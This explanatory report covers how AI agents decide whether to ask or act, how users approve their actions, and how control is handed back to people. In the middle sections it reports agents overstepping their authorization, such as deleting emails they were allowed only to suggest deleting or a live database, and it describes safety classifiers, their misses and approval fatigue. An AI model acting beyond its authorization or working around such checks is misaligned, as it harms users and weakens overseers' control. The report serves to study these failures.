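In the second experiment, 30 passers-by used a robot arm to pick up cups of sweets. The "assistance" steered towards three false goals arranged in a triangle around the cups. When the person and the assistance had equal control, people succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts, or 35%. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty for each person based on their results. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts, and success rates rose slightly with practice.

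Some people first moved the arm around to see how it would respond, which a goal-inference system could misread as reaching for something. Others found a place above the cup where the arm would stay almost still, then lowered the arm from there. Aronson and Short show mathematically that such places exist because the pulls toward the listed goals can balance inside the area those goals enclose. Nobody did the task without the misdirected assistance, so the experiment does not show how much it hindered people. The tasks were also simple enough to learn in minutes.

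Adaptation can help if people can see what the robot has inferred. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's real goal significantly more of the time when an interface gave the person feedback about the robot's inference. The inference method was the same with and without feedback, so the improvement came from how people steered.

Users of software agents adapt to an agent's behaviour by changing their prompts. Suppose an agent has twice booked flights slightly above a traveller's limit of $350. The traveller now asks for one under $300, expecting the agent to overshoot. If the agent takes the number literally, it will reject a good flight at $310. It could avoid this by showing the traveller the limit it is applying and the best flight just above it. This is again an analogy, since neither experiment by Aronson and Short involved a language model.

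### The ask-or-act rule

All of these methods depend on further input from the person. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes assistance designed to draw out commands that reveal more about the person's goal, which it calls "inverse legibility". A software agent can't do this when its user is away, so it has to decide whether its uncertainty justifies an interruption.

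If p is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong act > cost of asking

In this example, p is 0.7 and a question costs the traveller the equivalent of 5 points.

| Ticket | Cost of a wrong act | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | 100 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 5 | Ask |
| Cheap to change | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 5 | Act |

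The agent is equally uncertain in both cases but should ask in only one. It would need to be more than 95% sure to buy the non-refundable ticket without asking, but only 50% sure to buy the other, so a single confidence threshold won't work for both.

With the non-refundable ticket, an agent that used hindsight optimisation would again wait for information that never comes. If it loses 1 point for each minute of delay, waiting always looks better than asking. But after half an hour it has lost 30 points, as much as it expected to lose by guessing, and still has no ticket.

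The rule assumes that the user's answer will settle the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The agent asks the most valuable question, provided its value outweighs the burden of asking it. If the traveller would reply "you choose" one time in five, the question about the non-refundable ticket is worth 24 points instead of 30. A question is worth nothing if its answer could not change the agent's action, even if the answer would be informative.

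Dong and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash guess animals, diagnose illnesses, recommend flights and shop from vague requests. The model estimated the probability of each possible goal and simulated the likely answers to each question it could ask. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one series of tests with Gemini, each question lost it between 0.01 and 0.20 points. At a penalty of 0.05, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. The researchers set the penalties themselves and did not measure how much the questions bothered anyone.

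The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates p. An agent that estimates a 3% chance of error when it is really 30% will put the expected loss from buying the non-refundable ticket at 3 points and buy it without asking. Dong and colleagues' method assigns probabilities only to goals on a list of candidates, so it can make the same error when the user's goal is missing from the list.

### What agents do with unclear requests

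Agents often fail to ask when they should, especially about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 fully specified computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each one vague or missing. It tested five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's information and tools, in 20,160 runs.

When the goal was unclear, agents' task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. A missing goal tends to stop the work, but an agent can carry on without a rule because nothing alerts it that the rule is missing. The test is harsh in counting violations of rules that the agent had no way to see.

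Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated the effect of an answer from how the same agent performed with complete instructions. They found clarification could help agents complete much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most constraint violations. How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models.

The ask-or-act rule depends on both how likely an error is and how serious it would be, and agents seem to neglect the seriousness. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They varied how clearly the instructions identified the action and its target, and whether a mistake would be contained or would affect a shared system. In 56–68% of the runs in which agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or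 did more than the task required. Signs that a mistake would be serious barely reduced how often they acted. The researchers had disabled confirmation prompts, a common safeguard, so these figures reflect the agents' own judgement.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar insensitivity to consequences. Each of its 263 pairs of tasks has one version that the agent should complete and another in which it should refuse or ask. An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should not. They abstained about equally often whether the task would change something or only produce a report.

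Being good at a task did not make a model better at recognising when to abstain. When a problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. By then it was too late to ask, because the traveller had lost the original seat.

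Training can improve an agent's judgment of when to ask, but the number of questions is a poor measure of that judgment. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a training method that led an agent to ask about 86% of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, the agent correctly judged whether a question was necessary 84% of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in accuracy.

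### When a lookup hides the other possibility

If an agent's tools hide the ambiguity in a request, the agent may have no reason to ask about it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel, for example, "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name. They varied what the search showed and recorded how often the agents went ahead. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI.

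| Matching records | What the search showed | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful, but only when something signals a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove mathematically that if the search returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, no agent can act less often when there are two before it asks. An instruction to be careful can therefore reduce wrong actions only by reducing right ones equally. The note had this drawback too, because it also stopped the newest models from acting in most cases with only one record.

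Researchers have tested whether software agents share the problem of a robot whose list of possible goals leaves out the user's. The agent is confident because the other reservation is not on its list.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the problem in a simulated shop, where 13 earlier models each handled 87 tasks. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the shop's lookup returned only the other customer, agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

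Showing the agents both customers reduced these errors to about 5% of conversations, but agents revealed the other customer's private data in roughly a third of conversations. The best solution was a lookup that required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. With this lookup, agents never changed the wrong account and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. This result depends on the user knowing the address and telling the truth, and a real shop would still need to verify the customer's identity.

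Asking also fails if the answer fits more than one possibility. The two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that identified the right customer.

### Choosing between acting, preparing, asking and stopping

These results suggest a procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The agent should first check whatever it can without changing anything, including whether a second record matches. It should then list the plausible interpretations, with "something else" among them, and choose one of four responses.

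| Response | When it fits | Rebooking example |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** | The likely interpretations share a next step that the agent can undo | Check the change fee and which seats are free |
| **Act** | The expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a question | Pick an aisle seat that the traveller can change for free, and mention it |
| **Ask** | The expected cost of an error is higher, and the answer would settle the choice | Ask which flight to take before buying a non-refundable ticket |
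| **Stop** | The instructions conflict, or no answer comes and a guess could do serious harm | Keep the original ticket and report what is undecided |

Some actions need the user's permission even when the agent is certain what the user wants, so this procedure doesn't replace approvals.

An agent that acts on an assumption should state it while the user can still reverse the action. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies responses to vague research requests by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or doesn't notice the problem. The work may be identical in the last two cases, but only a stated assumption gives the user something to correct. Agents don't reliably state their assumptions unprompted. When Zhao and colleagues made actions reversible for 13 earlier models, the models that had been holding back acted more. Twelve models acted despite a count of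 two records, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases.

When an agent asks the user a question, it should give the options and their consequences, such as "The 9:00 flight costs $80 more but arrives before your meeting. Should I book it, the 14:00 or neither?" It should also say what it will do if it gets no reply. It can keep preparing while it waits, but it should reconsider waiting if that becomes riskier, for instance because only two seats are left.

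### The objection that questions defeat delegation

The traveller could rebook the flight by hand in twenty minutes. If the agent interrupts ten times for two minutes each, it saves no time and disrupts whatever else the traveller is doing. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, agents that asked a fixed number of questions did better at first as that number rose, then worse as the burden of the questions outweighed their benefit.

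The ask-or-act rule already allows for this objection, which is a good argument against asking about everything. Suppose a trip involves ten choices and the agent has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. It loses 5 points for each question it asks, 20 for a wrong guess on any of nine choices, and 300 for a wrong guess on the tenth, a non-refundable fare. Asking about all ten loses 50 points. Guessing every time loses 48 on average, and asking only about the fare loses 23 on average.

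It is hard to know how much a question will burden the user. The same message might barely disturb the traveller at a bus stop but badly disrupt a job interview. Asking several questions in one message may also be less disruptive than spreading them over an afternoon. None of these studies measured this burden on real users, so a designer would have to measure how long people take to answer, how often they ignore a question and when they give up and do the task themselves.

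## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

The ask-or-act rule deals with an agent's uncertainty about what the user wants, while approvals determine which decisions the agent may make at all. Even if the traveller has named the flight, they probably want to see the total before paying $640.

A software agent usually can't average its choice with the user's, so the designer arbitrates by assigning each plan, step or class of action to the user, the agent or both. When both are involved, the agent usually proposes and the user approves. In the rebooking, the traveller might type the password, the agent might search for flights, and both might take part in the payment.

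### Levels of automation

Engineers have long described such divisions with scales. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels. At level 1, the person decides and does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

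They also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An agent might gather and compare fares without asking the traveller but need approval for its choice of flight.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role instead.

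| Level | User's role | What this would mean for the rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller does the booking, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising the fare rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work, and the traveller can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the traveller for preferences along the way |
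| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a flight and contacts the traveller only for a sign-off, a password or a problem it can't solve |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the traveller can only read the log or shut it off |

The older scale describes what the computer does with a decision, and the newer one describes the person's job during the whole task. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability, so a highly capable agent still has a low level if it has to consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. For example, an agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but very little agency.

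Giving a whole agent a single level of autonomy leaves out most of what a designer has to decide. OpenAI's Dots do research on their own, need approval for purchases and leave password changes to the user, so one agent can work at several levels. The level also doesn't show whether an action can be undone or whether the approver is paying attention. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an agent that can generate revenue alone and one that needs a simple approval first.

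The approver may not be the person who gave the agent its task. Microsoft's prerelease documentation describes a computer-use agent that asks a person named in its settings when it needs confirmation.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. For an agent like a Dot, a certificate would be more informative if it listed a level for each class of action.

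### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Attention it takes | Errors it can catch | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve the plan** | A few minutes at the start | Misread goals and missing preferences | The agent carries out a good plan badly |
| **Approve every action** | A decision at every step | Any error that is visible in a single step | The user clicks "yes" without reading |
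| **Approve only risky actions** | An occasional decision | Errors in the actions that the system flags | A harmful action goes ahead without a request |
| **Work side by side** | Continuous, though the user also gets work done | Errors close to the user's own part of the job | Each leaves a check to the other |
| **Set limits in advance** | Some at the start, and more when the task changes | Any action that crosses a limit | The agent gets stuck on legitimate work, or a loose limit stops nothing |

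People often combine several kinds of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Much of the developers' effort went into preventing mistakes, whereas earlier research had mostly portrayed oversight as a reaction to what an agent had already done.

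### Approving the plan

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan contains many choices that a user might prefer to make differently, whereas most single commands are routine, so the difference may not mean that users check plans more carefully.

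In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared planning with other oversight strategies. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people stop such actions to the same degree once they were visible. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy affected how many problems people faced more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them.

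Suppose an agent without an approved plan does something problematic in 40 of 100 tasks, and users stop a quarter of these actions, so 30 go through. If an approved plan cuts the number of problematic actions to 20 and users still stop a quarter, 15 go through. Half as many problematic actions now go through, but users are no better at catching them. They could easily credit their own watchfulness for the improvement and be unprepared for the problems that remain.

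No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in trust, and those differences depended on the context. Participants' comments suggested that a button to intervene was not enough, because people also had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a moment called for their judgement. Chen and colleagues describe this as risky moments becoming legible. Roboticists use the same word when an observer has to guess a robot's goal, but here the observer has to notice that a decision matters.

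The research institute Data & Society (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap": errors can arise when an agent turns a goal into a plan and again when it turns the plan into actions. Asking the user to approve the plan can catch a misread goal but, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, not a wrong value in a low-level command. For example, a traveller may approve "book the Thursday flight", and the agent may then enter 19 March instead of 12 March.

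Users don't always allow for the gap between an agent's plan and its actions. Experienced developers often treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

### Approving every action

If the agent stops for approval before every action, the user has a chance to prevent any error that is visible in a single step. But people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

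However, a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If 198 of an agent's 200 actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the 200. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to plant a dangerous one and see whether they reject it.

In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

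The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers would. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have clicked through them faster from the start. And Anthropic was testing its own product against the reviews it was about to replace. Even so, only a very large correction would make a 14% detection rate look dependable.

Many users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Requiring too much of users' attention can therefore result in no review at all.

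### Approving only risky actions

The usual remedy is a gate, which lets routine actions through and asks the user about the rest. The share of harmful actions it stops is

share stopped = share the gate flags × share of flagged actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful

In this example, an agent takes 200 actions, of which two are harmful. Reviewing all of them at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes, much longer than the traveller would need to rebook the flight by hand. The gate flags 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer recognises half of those, so together they stop 45% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.5). For the table, we assume that the gate also flags 10% of harmless actions.

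| Arrangement | Requests to review | Time | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, recognising 14% | 200 | 50 minutes | 14% |
| Gate, with a reviewer who recognises 50% | 22 | 5 minutes | 45% |
| Gate that flags every harmful action, same reviewer | 22 | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Original gate, with a reviewer who recognises 80% | 22 | 5 minutes | 72% |
| Original gate blocks everything it flags | 0 | None | 90% |

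The gate saves most of the reviewer's time, but at least one of the two harmful actions still gets through about 80% of the time, assuming neither is harder than the other for the gate or the reviewer to catch. Improving the reviewer's performance, perhaps with a better display or fewer requests, would help much more than making the gate perfect. Blocking without asking stops the most harm, but here it would also stop about 20 harmless actions.

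Anthropic's experiment provides real numbers for this calculation. Its automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and testers rejected 137 of those 937. If the check had only referred the commands to the testers, and they had made the same decisions, 13% of the dangerous commands would have been stopped. Testers might have done better with fewer requests to review, but they would have had to reject all 937 to match the check acting alone.

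This is roughly why Anthropic built auto mode to block actions instead of asking the user about them. It became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Reading and searching files need no approval, because neither changes anything. Edits inside the project folder also need no approval, since developers can review and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one.

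The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from this input so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

In tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

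Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that such people are rare. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

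A gate also needs the right definition of risk. Anthropic's classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It could easily allow payment for a ticket on the wrong Thursday, because the traveller asked for a ticket. A gate for a travel-booking agent would have to flag every payment so that the traveller can check the date.

The timing of approval requests affects efficiency as well as safety. A blog post by Ou summarises a study that weighed the time spent confirming an agent's work against the time spent diagnosing, correcting and redoing it after an error. Confirming at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

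### Working side by side

At Feng and colleagues' level 2, the traveller might choose the flight while the agent checks whether the hotel can move the dates. This takes the traveller's continuous attention, but the agent does part of the job. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for work that agents can't complete reliably, or that people have reasons to do themselves, such as practising a language.

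People are well placed to catch errors where the agent's work has to fit with their own. A traveller who has just chosen a Thursday flight is likely to notice a hotel booking that starts on Wednesday. They are less likely to notice a task that neither they nor the agent has done. If the traveller assumes that the agent has read the baggage rules, but the agent has left them to the traveller as part of choosing the flight, the traveller may discover the mistake only at the airport. Magentic-UI supports dividing work in this way, but Feng and colleagues treat how to divide tasks and hand them over between person and agent as unsolved design problems.

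### Setting limits in advance

A limit can work while the user is asleep. A payment card that declines anything above $500 stops a $900 purchase, however good the agent's reasons seem. Telling the agent "don't spend more than $500" is weaker, because the model that might make the mistake also has to interpret the rule.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make the same objection to the instruction files that many coding agents use. Of the 21 deployed agent systems they examined in April 2026, 16 let users restrict what the agent could reach, 15 asked for approval while it worked, and 14 let users write rules for it.

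Limits on an agent tend to loosen over time. A user who clicks "always allow" when busy has little reason to withdraw the permission later, and Wang and colleagues found no system with a principled way of both widening and narrowing access as the work changes. They attribute a Replit agent's deletion of a live database in July 2025 to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work.

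Users will notice a limit that is too tight because the agent stops, but they may not notice one that is too loose until something breaks. Precise rules are also hard to write. Wang and colleagues cite a system that used a language model to generate rules and produced only about 71% of the necessary ones. Even a precise rule can miss a mistake, since a $500 spending limit won't stop an agent from buying a $450 ticket for the wrong day.

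### When agents exceed their authority

Limits that the computer enforces would matter less if agents reliably respected the limits that users state. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent deletes some of them. The deleted emails were all unimportant, but the agent had permission only to make suggestions.

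The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They ran each task with four models, three harnesses and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing in the test environment blocked the unauthorised action, and the agent could always finish the task without it.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). This fits the earlier finding that agents tend to neglect how serious a mistake would be.

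Ordinary pressures in the agent's situation led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%), so a defence designed only to detect attackers would miss much of the problem. All the tasks were derived from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use.

Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user in these tests also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a person who approves 97% of requests might have approved many of them.

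### Necessary limits or an appearance of control

Wang and colleagues argue that agents need human decisions because no model can infer a preference that the prompt leaves out. Adding a second model to judge the agent's actions doesn't fully solve this, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the judge too.

They also point out that companies independently settled on approvals and limits, while none of the 21 systems used a model to check each action against the user's intent. The second point is already out of date, because auto mode does something very similar and is now a default, with the user as a fallback. The popularity of approvals was also weak evidence that they work, because a confirmation box is easy to build and companies may like having a record of the user's click if something goes wrong.

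Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make good oversight harder. The user has to pursue their own goal while checking technical detail that arrives faster than they can read it. The agent also presents its choice first, and people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising AI systems weakens the skills that supervision requires. They suggest taking deliberate pauses, training supervisors to recognize signs of fatigue, and rotating them. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, including essay writing. The drop in detection among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so it supports the claim about fatigue but not the claim about lost skills.

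An approval can both give the agent authority and catch its mistakes. The evidence against approvals is about how well they catch mistakes. The agent still needs the traveller's consent to spend their money, even if the traveller would overlook a wrong date. But a designer shouldn't assume that asking for consent will also catch such errors.

An approval works as a check only if it comes before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible has only notified the user. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the user needs an independent basis for judgement and that a refusal has to stop the action. It also cites research showing that interruptions help only if they make people think rather than click out of habit. For instance, an approval screen could leave the travel date blank and have the user enter the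 one they need.

A user's clicks are weak evidence of whether they are thinking carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, warns that a user who does little may be reasoning carefully while a busy one is checking superficially. A visible failure seemed to make participants engage again, but the relevant comparison included only six people.

Users can stop approving each step and still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than others but also interrupt the agent more. They may have moved their attention from routine steps to unusual ones, although how often they interrupt doesn't show whether they do so at the right moments.

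### Dividing up the rebooked trip

For the traveller, a sensible allocation would combine several of these arrangements and keep the number of approvals small.

| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and read the fare rules | Agent | Nothing changes |
| Select a flight without paying | Agent | The traveller can undo it |
| Pay for the ticket | Agent proposes, traveller approves | It spends the traveller's money and may be non-refundable |
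| Cancel the old hotel booking | Agent proposes, traveller approves | The room may not be available again |
| Enter the airline password | Traveller | The agent doesn't need to know it |
| Spend more than $500 | Nobody, unless the traveller raises the card's limit | The limit holds even if the traveller isn't paying attention |

The agent should ask for approval of the payment and the cancellation together, because the traveller may not want one without the other. It should then pay before it cancels, so that a failed payment doesn't leave the traveller without a room for the original trip.

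Each approval should cover one flight on one date at one price. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that what an agent has checked can change in the short delay before it acts. If the fare rises from $420 to $480 while the traveller is reading the request, the new price is still within the card's limit, but the traveller hasn't agreed to it. The agent has to check the total again just before paying and ask again if it has changed.

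## Handing control back to a person

When the agent asks for approval, the traveller makes one decision and leaves the rest of the job to the agent. Sometimes the agent can't continue, perhaps because the hotel is full or the airline insists on speaking to the passenger, and the traveller has to take over a half-finished job. People usually find it harder to take control back from a machine than to give it away. Researchers have studied the reasons in factories, simulators and cars.

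### Why watching is poor preparation for acting

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they could, then left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when something went wrong.

An operator who controls a process by hand keeps in mind its current state and what it will probably do next. This understanding takes time to develop. Bainbridge notes that operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have that time and acts on very little information.

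Skill also fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long time only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. They also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

Both problems get worse when the person is rarely needed. Even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

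Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps to make decisions, until it failed and they had to decide alone. The researchers varied how much control people kept while the system was working, and this strongly affected how much awareness of the situation they lost. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working with the information and were only receiving it.

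In a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task at several levels of automation. Automation helped them most when it carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This result is awkward for software agents, because people use them to carry out actions.

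### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars can drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Researchers usually measure takeover time from this request to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

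The table shows how takeover time differed between pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Compared with | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | Not holding one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | No other task | 0.29 seconds longer |
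| Second takeover | First takeover | 1.00 second shorter |
| Warning by sound or vibration | Visual warning only | 1.41 seconds shorter (five or fewer studies) |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 seconds longer (five or fewer studies) |

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the effects multiply. In an urgent situation with a warning sound, a driver looking at a mounted screen takes about 2.15 seconds to take back control. Holding a device multiplies this time by 1.26, and having to consider other traffic multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the estimate is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

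Drivers don't always respond as fast as they can. When they have more time, they may check the mirrors or adjust their position first. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests.

An average is a poor basis for a safety margin, because accidents depend on the slowest responses. The published averages also leave out people who never responded. In simulations without an emergency, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers needed from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They advised designers to plan for this whole range.

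### From the first touch to steady control

Takeover time ends when the driver first steers or brakes, which may be well before they are driving properly. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed how 37 people resumed control in a motorway simulator. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds.

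In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to hold a steady position in their lane. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds but more than a kilometre in 35. Drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off on a schedule. Expecting the change may not be the only reason, since in the other drive the automation switched off when they were already distracted.

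A very fast takeover can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Rewarding only speed could therefore make handoffs worse.

More recent work asks how much warning drivers need. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and recommend adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation:

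time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to settle and allows for errors in the prediction. In studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended time budgets allowed 6 seconds more. By that standard, a driver who will probably need 4 seconds should get about 10.

The 6-second figure is rough. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and in 8 of the 11 studies listed, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. Some of these researchers might have recommended more time if they had tested longer budgets. But drivers may take a request that comes too early for a false alarm and ignore it.

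### What changes when the machine can pause

A software agent can usually stop without causing a collision, so the traveller can finish lunch before taking over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and pausing an agent is usually both. But while the agent is paused, the fare may rise, the login may expire and the hotel's free cancellation period may end. A colleague may also act on an email that the agent has already sent.

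The person may also have to take over far more work than a driver does. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that public models complete half of tasks, largely software tasks, that take skilled people up to 27 hours. It also reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

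Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a person, though an agent may take much less time. A model that fails half the time may leave someone with several days' worth of work that doesn't function. Figures for such long tasks are uncertain. For an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

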